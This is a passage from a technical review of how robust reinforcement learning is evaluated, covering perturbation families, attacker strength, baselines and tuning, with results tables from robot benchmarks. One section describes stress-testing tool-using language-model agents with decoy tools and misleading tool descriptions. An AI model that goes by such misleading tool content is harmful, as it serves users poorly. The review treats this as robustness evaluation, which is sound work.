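| OTP | 1.06 | 87% |
| Action adversary, 10% of steps | 0.95 | 88% |
| Action adversary, 5% of steps | 1.05 | 82% |

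Randomizing the tested parameter during training raised reward by 14%, while randomizing a different one raised it by 2% and barely improved safety. Training with a heavier pole did little to prepare the policy for a longer one. Both kinds of training vary the robot's physics, so describing a test as "changed physics" is not enough to establish that the policy was trained on that kind of change.

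The choice between the two baselines also changes how much reward OTP appears to give up. On average, OTP loses 0.08 in reward relative to the baseline that trained on the tested parameter, but gains 0.04 relative to the other, a difference that is not statistically significant. Comparing OTP with only the first baseline would therefore suggest that it gives up reward for safety, when part of the 0.08 gap comes from that baseline's advantage of training with advance knowledge of which parameter would change.

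The comparison with the first baseline is still useful if engineers have that knowledge, but it misleads readers who treat the 0.08 as the performance OTP loses by being robust to unknown changes. Even the 1.14 combines two cases, because half of the test range lies inside the baseline's training range and half lies outside.

Queeney and colleagues found that OTP earned less reward than standard safe training in the nominal environment in most cases, but more on average across the perturbed environments.

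### When practising on the test conditions still fails

A baseline can be weak even when it has access to the test ranges. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained a policy against several adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. They illustrate why with a robot that walks east in a side wind. If a single adversary always makes the wind blow from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind stops or turns. With several adversaries, it has to prepare for wind from either side.

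The adversaries added small errors to the robot's motor commands, while the tests changed mass and friction. For the adversarial methods, these were cross-family tests. The domain randomization baseline, by contrast, trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that made up the validation set, which the team used to choose settings for every method. They then ran eight further tests that gave different body parts different friction. Only these further tests were held out, in the sense of being absent from both training and tuning. The scores are average returns over ten seeds:

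| Robot and tests | PPO | Domain randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
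| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The Hopper results show how a baseline can bias a comparison when it was trained on the kind of perturbation being tested. Training against three adversaries trailed domain randomization by an average of 623 on the validation tests, but by 38 on the held-out tests. Ant showed no such effect, with gaps of 311 and 341. The held-out tests were still much closer to the training used for domain randomization than to that of the adversarial methods, because they used new arrangements of friction values from the ends of the domain randomization range.

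On HalfCheetah, domain randomization scored 32% below plain PPO even on the ranges it was trained on. This gap cannot be a real tradeoff for robustness, because domain randomization is meant to maximize the average score over its training range, and PPO's policy is one of the candidates. Apart from sampling error, the randomized policy therefore fell at least 1,795 points short of the highest achievable average. Vinitsky and colleagues found that it did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere, and they attribute part of the problem to optimisation difficulties.

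The training range made the problem worse. It scaled friction by 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out the nominal value of 1. When the team changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah. A reader would conclude from the first range that adversarial training performs better on average than domain randomization, and from the second that it performs worse.

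These 2020 results come from one implementation. In the 2026 tests on Hopper, DR-SAC performed best under changed physics, so domain randomization is not generally a weak baseline. The HalfCheetah result is a reason to check that a baseline has learned to perform under its own training conditions before comparing other methods with it.

The 2020 study also found that a test can be too familiar even when it stays within one family. Each policy trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against adversaries from other training runs, although all of them could make errors of the same size. Policies trained against three adversaries held up when the team swapped the opponents. Reporting the return against the training adversary alone would have hidden the difference. (How hard the test adversary tries is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

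### Evidence that robustness carries over

Several results suggest that robustness sometimes carries over from one family of perturbations to another. OTP improved reward and safety under physical changes that it never simulated, and the adversarial populations improved on PPO in all six rows of the table above. If robustness never carried over, every method would need separate training and testing for each possible fault.

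The clearest recent example comes from software agents. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, studied language models that complete tasks by calling tools such as databases and web services. They defined 22 perturbations in four groups:

- Observation changes put typos or rewordings into the request or the tool descriptions.
- Action changes add decoy tools, some with the same name as the correct one.
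- Reward changes add misleading names or misleading claims about a tool's speed and price.
- Transition changes make the first tool call fail, for example with a timeout.

The team used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on examples from the first three groups, deliberately leaving out failed calls. They trained a comparison model of the same size in the same way, but on clean examples. When tested with failed calls, the comparison model had an accuracy of 32.3%, and the model trained on perturbations had 41.2%. The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy shrank by about 27%.

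The model trained on decoys and misleading descriptions probably did better because it tried again more often. The comparison model failed 808 of these tests, and in 380 of them it did not try another call. The other model failed 702 and gave up in about 240. It made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, but enough of its extra attempts succeeded to reduce its total failures. Its training seems to have taught it a general habit of trying again, which also helps after a timeout.

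The improvement is smaller when measured against the original model, which scored 37.1% with failed calls before any of this reinforcement learning. Training on clean examples lowered that score to 32.3%, so about half of the 8.9-point gain from perturbed training only restored performance lost in clean training. Clean training had therefore made the model less robust, which a test on clean tasks would not have revealed.

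A second experiment in the same study measures how much is lost when a family of perturbations is missing from training. Training only on observation and action changes raised accuracy under misleading names and claims from 18.8% to 23.0%. When the training set also included misleading names and claims but stayed the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on the other families therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement gained by including the tested family.

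Zhou and colleagues found no sign that training on perturbations lowered clean accuracy, which was 64.3% for the model trained on them and 63.8% for the comparison model. But with only 199 clean tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 6.5 points, so they could have missed a drop of a few points.

### Evidence that the kind of perturbation matters

Robot manipulation gives a less encouraging picture. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests vision-language-action models and related policies on household-style tasks with 42 kinds of perturbation. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned a model called π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of perturbation. They then tested it on new tasks with the same five kinds:

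| Perturbation | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle in the robot's path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Robot's starting state | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Position of the object | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Position of the place where the object goes | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |

Overall success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, mostly because the model learned a way around obstacles that worked in new tasks. It still failed about four times out of five when there were camera errors. The tests used the same kinds of perturbation as the training, so they provide evidence about transfer between tasks but not about how well the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. The model also learned from demonstrations rather than trial and error.

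The benchmark's main results also compare two versions of a model called OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned on the original, unperturbed tasks and the other on data that included perturbations from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. Under perturbations present from the start of an episode, they scored 59.3% and 59.2%. Under perturbations that appeared partway through, they scored 64.3% and 63.8%, and in nominal conditions they scored 92.5% and 92.1%. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus perturbations brought no visible gain on this benchmark's perturbations, and it lowered scores by at most 0.5 percentage points.

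The timing of a change can matter as much as its kind. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes matched pairs of tests in which the same kind of change occurs either before or during an episode. Moving the object's target location reduced the success rate of the LingBot-VA policy to 56.7% when the move came before the episode and to 29.2% when it came during it. Camera changes showed the reverse pattern, with 6.3% success when the change came before the episode and 60.8% when it came during it. A test perturbation of the same family and size as one used in training can therefore still be unfamiliar if its timing differs.

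### Several perturbations at once

A real robot is likely to have a slightly wrong mass, a worn motor and a delayed signal at once. Chen and colleagues ran the two combined tests in RobustRLlib, on Hopper and the pushing arm, with the strongest online and offline robust methods, ATLA-SA and RORL. In both tasks, combining the perturbations lowered scores more than any single one did, and both methods fell below half of their nominal scores. Among the single perturbations, changed physics lowered scores the most. The order of the others depended on the task. Delay alone removed about two-thirds of the score on Hopper, where a late correction makes the robot fall, while moving the goal removed about a quarter of the arm's score.

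This test included two robust policies but no standard policy, so it shows the limits of robust training but not its cost. In a combined test, the robust policy might lose more than half of its return and still be far ahead of the standard policy, or it might have no advantage left.

Success under each perturbation separately does not reliably predict success under both at once. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a policy called Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time under one perturbation and 99.2% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 87% of the time under both, but it succeeded 12.9% of the time. The other four policies in that test fell to between 9.2% and 12.5%.

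The perturbations may interact in a way that none of the five policies can handle, but the policies' scores all fell to a similar level, which could also mean that most of the combined tasks are impossible. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a policy that always solved one and never solved the others would score 12.5%, close to what all five policies achieved. The benchmark's six rounds of human checks covered 1,648 task variants with a single perturbation each, so they do not show that the combined tasks are solvable.

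## How does the strength of the test-time attacker affect the comparison?

Testing a policy against the worst possible sensor errors is harder than testing it with the robot's mass set to 1.4 times nominal, because researchers have to search for those errors. Ant's policy takes in 111 readings at every step, and the most harmful combination of errors differs from one policy to the next. A weak search finds only mild errors, which gives the policy too high a score. If the search does worse against a robust policy than against a standard one, the study will overstate how much robustness was gained for a small loss in nominal return.

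### Searching for the worst case

Let ν be an attacker that replaces each true state s with a false reading ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The worst-case return of a policy π is then

W(π) = min over ν of J(π, ν)

Any attacker that a study actually finds leaves the policy with a return of at least W(π). If g(π) is the amount by which that return exceeds W(π), then

measured gain = W(π_rob) − W(π_std) + g(π_rob) − g(π_std)

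A weak search can therefore bias the gain from robustness in either direction, depending on which policy it tests less thoroughly.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacking a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process. The attacker's action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. In a small problem, researchers can therefore compute the worst case. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), computed it for an agent on a grid with one goal and several traps. The agent's policy was exactly optimal without an attacker, but an attacker that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell repeatedly drove it into a trap, so the weakness does not come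 only from neural networks. For a robot with continuous readings, researchers can only approximate the worst case.

### From random noise to trained adversaries

Most studies use some of these tests, which generally get harder down the list:

- Random noise adds errors from the permitted range without regard to the policy.
- Gradient-based attacks use the derivatives of a neural network to choose a harmful reading at each step. One version, maximal action difference, looks for the reading that changes the robot's action most. Another, Robust Sarsa, first learns to estimate the policy's future return and then looks for the reading that lowers the estimate.
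- A learned adversary trains by reinforcement learning over whole episodes. It can accept a small loss now in order to steer the robot into a position from which it will fall later.

The 2020 paper shows how misleading the easier tests can be. Its standard PPO policy for the walker earned 4,620 in the nominal environment, 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under maximal action difference. Anyone who ran only those tests would have judged the policy robust, but Robust Sarsa cut its return to 914. The paper's own method, SA-PPO, penalises a policy during training if a permitted change in the readings would change its actions much. One version of it earned 4,487 in the nominal environment, 133 less than standard PPO. It did no better than standard PPO under random noise or maximal action difference, but it earned 2,168 under Robust Sarsa, about 1,250 more.

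*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) made the learned adversary's task easier with an attack called PA-AD. A learner chooses only the direction in which to push the robot's action, and a gradient-based step finds the false reading that pushes it that way. The learner no longer has to choose 111 errors at once, but the attacker needs access to the policy's network.

### One robot under six tests

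Ant gives the clearest comparison because PPO and ATLA both trained on it for 10 million steps, while ATLA trained longer than PPO on the other robots. The ATLA policy here also has a memory and is trained with SA-PPO's penalty. The first five rows come from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which reports each method's run with median robustness, and the last row comes from Sun and colleagues. The attacker has the same limit in every row.

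| Test | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | SA-PPO minus PPO | ATLA minus PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,359 | −1,395 | −328 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 | 5,366 | −275 | 105 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,759 | 4,662 | 5,240 | 2,903 | 3,481 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 3,412 | 4,136 | 3,144 | 3,868 |
| Learned adversary | −872 | 2,511 | 3,765 | 3,383 | 4,637 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | −1,296 | 220 | 1,284 | 2,800 |

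If random noise is the only test, SA-PPO looks like a poor choice, because its return is 1,395 lower than PPO's in the nominal environment and also lower under noise. The comparison shifts toward SA-PPO with each of the next three tests, because PPO's return falls faster. Under the learned adversary, SA-PPO's return is 3,383 higher than PPO's, a gain of 2.4 points for each point of nominal return lost. Under PA-AD, the gain is only 0.9 points for each point lost.

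The robust policies still outperform PPO under PA-AD, so the training in the early papers did help. But those papers' estimates of worst-case return were far too high. In 2021, the ATLA policy seemed to keep 70% of its nominal return in the worst case, but it kept 4% under PA-AD.

A stronger attack can also change how two robust methods compare. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's return was 2,030 higher than SA-PPO's under the learned adversary but only 64 higher under the stronger PA-AD attack, a difference well within the spread between episodes. Without an attack, ATLA's return was about 2,500 higher.

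The strength of a learned adversary depends on how well it is trained. In the Atari game *Boxing*, where the policy sees an image, a standard agent scored 96 without attack, 95 under random noise and 94 under the 2021 type of learned adversary. PA-AD reduced its score to 19. Learned adversaries work better on robots, but even there they are not always the strongest attack. The HalfCheetah policy trained with ATLA earned 5,058 against the learned adversary and 4,806 under Robust Sarsa. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each policy, tried 30 versions of Robust Sarsa, and reported the lowest return from any attack. A study with less computing power would probably have reported higher worst-case returns for the same policies.

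### Smoothed agents and other later tests

Randomized smoothing, a different defence, adds random noise to the agent's reading many times, works out an action for each noisy copy and combines the answers, so that a small false reading has less influence. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that the usual gradient-based attack was a poor test of such agents because it ignored the added noise. They built an attack that accounts for the noise and tried both attacks on S-DQN, their own smoothed agent for Atari games. The usual attack lowered its score by 23.6% on average, and the adapted attack by 61.8%. In *Freeway*, the score fell from 34 to 32 under the usual attack and to 6.6 under the adapted one. This is good evidence that earlier tests of smoothed game agents were too easy, but because the comparison used a new agent, it does not show how far off the older scores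 were. For robots trained with PPO, adapting the attack made no significant difference.

The same study found that earlier smoothed agents performed much worse without attack than their unsmoothed versions. On a scale where an undefended agent scores 1 without attack, three robust game agents scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Adding smoothing after training lowered each of those scores by about 0.61, and raised the agents' scores under the largest gradient-based attack by no more than 0.04. S-DQN, which learns during training to remove the noise, avoided most of this loss. It scored 0.99 without attack and 0.38 under the largest attack, where the undefended agent scored 0. All the smoothed agents used the same noise levels, which may have suited S-DQN better than agents trained without noise.

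Its retests of the older robot policies gave mixed results. On Hopper, with the same attack limit as in 2020, SA-PPO had a nominal return of 2,772, which was 549 below PPO's 3,321. The 2020 paper had reported a nominal gain of about 355 for the same version of the method. On the walker, SA-PPO still matched PPO in the nominal environment, but ATLA no longer did better than PPO under attack. Its lowest return was 263, and PPO's was 275. That test allowed errors 50% larger than in 2021, so the result reflects the larger attack limit as well as any improvement in the search.

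The new smoothed robot policies may have hidden weaknesses too. One of them, trained with an ATLA-style adversary, had a return of 4,897 on the walker task without attack and 5,010 against a learned adversary, so the adversary had clearly failed to find a harmful attack. A gradient-based attack reduced the policy's return to 2,170.

Later work mostly supports the case for stronger tests. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes earlier robust methods as not robust enough against stronger attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Korkmaz's 2023 finding that leading robust Atari agents, including those from the 2020 paper, were still vulnerable to directions of error that do not depend on the policy. *WMAttack* (2026) treats the test for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment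 as an automated search with a fixed budget, which at least makes the amount of searching explicit.

Smoothing can also provide a lower bound on the worst case, through a certificate proving that a chosen percentile of the return cannot fall below a given value. An attack provides only an upper bound. So far, the certificates cover much smaller errors than the attacks allow. The largest certified limit for the walker in the 2024 study was 0.01 on the total length of the error vector, while an attack limit of 0.075 on each of 17 readings allows a total length of about 0.31.

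### RoAd-RL

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) introduces a library that tests attacks and defences under one protocol. Its defences are filters that alter the readings before they reach an ordinary policy, which needs no retraining. They include averaging the last three readings (temporal smoothing), taking a median over five, adding random noise, rounding readings to coarse values (feature squeezing), clipping outliers, and replacing readings that look suspicious.

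The team trained DQN (a method for choosing among a fixed list of actions), PPO and SAC on a lunar landing task and a highway driving task. They tested the six resulting agents with eight defence settings under three gradient-based attacks and an attack-free condition, for a total of 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, with 40 episodes for each combination of three seeds and five attack limits from 0 to 0.05. The seeds repeat the test but not the training. The score is the area under the curve of return against attack limit, divided by the area for the undefended agent without attack, so 1 means no loss.

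Some results for SAC, under an attack that takes ten gradient steps, show how much the value of a defence depends on the task:

| Defence | Lunar landing | Highway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Temporal smoothing | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Replacing suspicious readings | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Temporal smoothing recovered part of the loss in lunar landing but nearly halved the score on the highway, where the attack had done no harm. Mohan and colleagues say that temporal smoothing performs consistently well, but the highway result contradicts this. Their conclusion that some defences do more damage than the attacks is better supported.

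The results table omits the attack-free runs with each defence, which would have shown directly how much each defence lowers nominal performance. The highway scores still give a good idea of this. Under all three attacks, the undefended SAC agent scored about 1.00 and the smoothed one between 0.53 and 0.55, so nearly all of the loss must come from the smoothing.

The benchmark is weaker evidence that any agent is robust, because it includes no learned adversary. It also applies the attack limit to each reading separately for agents with a fixed list of actions, but to the length of the whole error vector for SAC. With the highway task's 25 readings, DQN's error vector could be five times as long as SAC's at the same limit, so SAC faced a much milder test. The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every listed combination, even with defences that severely hurt SAC's performance, but an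 agent that always took the same action would get the same score. In lunar landing, PPO often scored above 1, which the team attributes to the agent being so poorly trained that small errors sometimes helped it.

### Can an attacker be too strong?

Unlike an ordinary faulty sensor, a learned adversary practises against the policy for many episodes and then picks a damaging error at every step. If Ant faces only random noise, the relevant result is in the second row of the table, where PPO keeps 93% of its nominal return and beats SA-PPO. A buyer who looked only at the PA-AD row would reject a PPO policy that might work well for years.

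How often attacks occur matters as much as how strong they are. If a robust policy's return is c lower than a standard one's in the nominal environment and v higher under attack, the robust policy has the higher average return once the share of attacked episodes exceeds c/(c + v). For SA-PPO on Ant, this threshold is 29% with the learned adversary and 52% with PA-AD. For ATLA it is 7% and 10%. A robot that someone is trying to sabotage could plausibly be attacked that often, and in that case the stronger test is the right one. For a robot with no adversary, ATLA gives up 328 in nominal return to protect against attacks that may never happen.

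An attacker that is too strong also makes the test uninformative, as impossible environments do. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that the problem can become trivial if the attacker can report any state. They therefore restrict it to states near the true one, such as those within a sensor's margin of error, so that the reading is inaccurate but still meaningful. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges that even an optimal defence may be useless against too powerful an attacker, and recommends detection as a way to restrict what the attacker can do. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that errors compound over an episode, so an overly aggressive attack can make a task effectively unsolvable.

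One way to check whether a policy can still do well at a given attack limit is to look for one that does. On the walker with the larger limit of 0.075, the best smoothed policy in the 2024 study scored 4,026 under the strongest of four attacks, compared with 4,566 without an attack. Success was therefore possible at that limit, even though PPO and ATLA both fell below 300.

The experiments represent sensor error with a single limit per robot, applied equally to every reading after rescaling: 0.05 for the walker, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah. Sun and colleagues kept the earlier values in 2021, which makes results comparable but doesn't make the values realistic. Real sensors differ in accuracy, so an error of the same rescaled size may be routine for one reading and implausible for another. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) proposes non-uniform limits for this kind of test,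 which could be set using sensor logs.

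## How much depends on the baseline and on tuning?

The cost of robustness is the difference in performance between two trained policies, and training rarely finds the best policy a method could produce. Even with sensible perturbations and a strong attacker, a study can misjudge the cost if one policy had more training, a better learning algorithm or more carefully tuned settings.

Suppose the best possible nominal return is 100 and an exact robust policy would earn 90, so the real nominal cost is 10. The shortfalls that training leaves change what a study measures:

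| Case | Standard policy, nominal return | Robust policy, nominal return | Measured nominal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both fully trained | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Standard policy undertrained | 88 | 90 | −2 |
| Robust method at poor default settings | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Both 12 points short | 88 | 78 | 10 |

An undertrained standard policy makes robustness appear to cause no loss in performance, and a badly configured robust method more than doubles the apparent loss. The two errors cancel in the last row, but researchers can't count on that.

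### Tuning effort

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues show that an untuned baseline can mislead. They compare a supposedly new algorithm for a lunar landing task with a freely available version of DQN, whose default settings suit a different problem. The new algorithm looks much better until they tune DQN for lunar landing, which greatly improves DQN's performance. They point out that researchers know their own algorithm far better than its rivals, and advise, if anything, giving the baselines a small advantage.

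In a paper that introduces a robust method, this bias tends to hide the method's loss of nominal performance, because the standard policy is tuned less carefully. The bias can reverse when a later paper uses the same method as a comparison and runs it at its default settings. A method could therefore appear to lose little nominal performance in the paper that proposes it and much more in later papers.

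*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much tuning can affect success. Its method, BGP, learns from recorded data to steer a four-legged robot through a maze. The researchers trained 16 policies at each of 60 combinations of three settings, then simulated searches of different lengths. The expected success rate was 65% after one evaluation, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. BGP is not a robustness method, but in a robustness study, a similar gap from unequal tuning could make either the robust method or the baseline look up to 19 points better when the two are equally good.

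Tuning on one task and testing on others can distort results too. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained policies against two kinds of interference with their actions and tuned the settings only on Hopper. On most robots, both robust versions beat the baseline even without perturbations, so the baseline was probably performing below its potential, as with RARL in 2017. On a pole-balancing task, one of the robust versions did worse than its non-robust counterpart. Tessler and colleagues suggest the Hopper settings as one possible reason. If they are right, part of that loss came from tuning.

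The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning a baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the proposed method, and stating the budget, such as 30 validation runs per algorithm. Equal budgets are a good rule, but they can still leave one method further from its best performance than the other. An adversarial method adds the adversary's learning rates and strength to the settings its base algorithm already needs, so 30 runs cover less of its possible settings.

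*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of learning from recorded data, used two checks that would help here. It set training lengths by finding the shortest one at which rewards stopped rising on a few test datasets. It also counted how often the best 10% of trials had a setting near the edge of its search range, since good results at the edge suggest that better ones lie outside it.

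Researchers also have to decide which score to tune for. If they choose a robust method's settings by nominal return, they will favour settings that give weak robustness, and both the loss in nominal return and the gain in robustness will shrink. If they choose by worst-case return, they may accept a large nominal loss for a small gain in robustness. Researchers should therefore report which score they used for tuning as well as the number of trials.

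### Paired and pooled gains in RobustRLlib

The choice of base algorithm can affect a method's score more than the robustness mechanism added to it. In the tests behind RobustRLlib's headline scores, Chen and colleagues compare robust methods with standard ones in two ways. A paired gain is a robust method's score minus the score of its base algorithm in the same conditions, averaged over a family of methods. A pooled gain is the family's average score minus the average score of all six standard algorithms.

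| Family of robust methods | Paired gain (95% interval) | Methods in paired gain | Pooled gain (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
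| Offline, generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The methods in the last row learn a model that generates plausible future states, and train the policy partly on those states. They have the largest pooled gain, 9.8 points, but it falls to 2.5 points when they are compared with their own base algorithm. For all three, that algorithm is IQL, a standard offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from its data. Plain IQL, with no robustness mechanism, was therefore already 7.3 points above the pool. About three quarters of the family's apparent advantage came from starting with a good base algorithm, and the interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero.

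The same effect is larger among methods that change the training data, which have a pooled gain of 7.6 and no paired gain. For offline methods that change the learning rule, the pooled gain is smaller than the paired gain because the two cover different methods. Only the offline version of ATLA has a matching base algorithm, IQL, which it beat by 3.8. If each method counts equally, the other two methods, RFQI and RORL, must have averaged about 1 point below the pool.

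The standard pool is also an odd basis for comparison. Two of its six algorithms learn online and four learn offline, and the two groups share only three of their six tasks, so a pooled gain can reflect differences between tasks as well as between methods. The pooled gain would be useful in practice only to someone who would otherwise pick one of the six algorithms at random.

The robust methods' headline lead at each severity level is also a pooled figure. When the table's rows are weighted by number of methods, the pooled gain averages about 7.9 points across 14 robust methods, and the paired gain averages about 4.1 points across the 10 that have a match. The lead is roughly half as large in the paired comparison, which is fairer, though the drop is partly due to the change in the set of methods.

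The paired gains still come from few methods. Two of the five are each based on a single method, so they are weak evidence about the family they are named after. Their intervals reflect variation between training runs, not between methods, so they do not show how well another method in the same family would perform.

All these scores come from perturbed environments, but pooling would distort a loss in nominal performance in the same way. If IQL also led the pool by 7.3 points in the nominal environment, a robust method that scored 5 points below IQL there would still appear 2.3 points better than standard learning.

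The direction of the error can depend on the task. In the same benchmark, SAC and other methods that reuse old experience generally scored higher on the walking and running robots, while PPO and similar methods did better in a maze and a car-racing game. Comparing a robust version of SAC with plain PPO would therefore tend to hide the performance lost to robustness on a walking robot and exaggerate it in the maze.

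*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports large differences between robust agents built on different base algorithms. On the walker, Robust-PPO trained for 5 million steps and scored 4,323 without attack and 281 under its worst attack. Robust-SAC trained for 1.5 million steps and scored 5,840 and 5,180. On Hopper, Robust-SAC scored 380 lower than Robust-PPO without attack but about 1,400 higher under the worst attack. Such comparisons can show which complete system works better, but they can't separate the performance lost to robustness from the difference between PPO and SAC.

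### Steps, networks and settings

Matching the base algorithm leaves other differences, as RobustRLlib's comparison of ATLA with PPO shows. ATLA gets 2,441 training iterations of 2,048 steps each and plain PPO gets 976, which accounts for their totals of about 5 million and 2 million steps. The settings differ too:

| Setting | PPO, all three robots | ATLA, Hopper | ATLA, walker | ATLA, HalfCheetah |
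| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 2 million | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Learning rate, policy | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate, return estimates | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

ATLA-SA also has a recurrent network, which gives it its 100-step memory. Its SA-PPO penalty is ten times weaker on HalfCheetah than on the other two robots. With a difference this large, ATLA-SA was probably tuned separately for each robot, while PPO uses the same settings for all three.

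Chen and colleagues disclose the difference in training length. They kept ATLA's official configuration and note that the original 2021 release used the same two training budgets. Their results are therefore comparable with the earlier ones but share the same confound.

The ATLA results therefore reflect several changes made together and do not show how much of the gain comes from the adversary. PPO was still improving between 1 and 2 million steps, so its policy may not have reached its best nominal return. If so, the measured loss in nominal return from ATLA would be too small. The effect of longer PPO training on ATLA's measured gain under perturbation is harder to predict, because more training in the nominal environment can also make a policy more specialised to it.

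ATLA's benefit does not come only from extra training. On Ant in 2021, PPO and ATLA both trained for 10 million steps, and ATLA performed far better under attack. The ATLA policy had a memory in this comparison too, so the result does not isolate the effect of the adversary either. The missing controls are plain PPO trained for 5 million steps, PPO with the same memory, and PPO with its own settings for each robot.

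The other online methods in RobustRLlib have more closely matched baselines. RARL trained for the same 2 million steps as PPO, and DR-SAC for the same 1 million as SAC, so extra policy training steps cannot explain their paired gain of 6.6 points. On the reaching arm, however, DR-SAC had a higher learning rate than SAC and gave less weight to later rewards, so the two are not exactly matched there.

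"The same amount of training" can also mean several things. On the benchmark's humanoid task, Chen and colleagues gave PPO and ATLA the same total of about 147 million interactions. Each ATLA iteration has one phase for the policy and one for the adversary, so the policy got only half as much training as plain PPO. An equal total is fair if interactions limit the project, but it can inflate the nominal cost if the policy has not finished learning. Equal numbers of interactions can also take different amounts of computing time. On the walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

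Network size can matter as much as the strength of the robust training. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) varied both for a method that uses an auxiliary network to estimate the worst case. Widening that network from 64 to 256 units per layer raised returns by roughly 40% to 120% when the test disturbed the actions, and by 100% to 250% when it changed the length of a pole. Tripling the size of the uncertainty set raised returns by about 60% to 160% and 50% to 150% in the same two tests. A sound robust method could therefore look ineffective because its network is too small.

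### Controls for extra data

Robust methods are often trained on more data than standard ones. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) tested whether the extra data explained their results in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. Their base algorithm was MPO, a method for continuous control that reuses stored experience. Both the standard and the robust agent acted only in the nominal environment. After each step, the robust agent also computed what would have happened in three altered simulators, for example with three different pole lengths, and learned from the outcome with the lowest estimated value. Tests used three alterations that were absent from training.

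The robust agent did better in the perturbed tests on all nine tasks, with five training runs per method. But it had learned from three simulated outcomes at every step, so the team ran several controls on two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum:

- They trained the standard agent for three times as many episodes. Its performance under perturbation did not improve and sometimes fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal environment.
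- They trained a domain randomization agent in the same three altered simulators. It did significantly worse than the robust agent.
- They changed which of the three simulators counted as nominal. The standard agent did better when the nominal environment was closer to the test environments, but the robust agent always did at least as well.

An agent that averages over the three simulated outcomes instead of taking the worst is a closer control, because it gets the same extra information. The team tested this version on all nine tasks, and it beat the standard agent on all but the one with a running robot. It did not outperform the worst-case agent. Much of the benefit on those eight tasks may therefore have come from the extra outcomes, with some more coming from the focus on the worst one.

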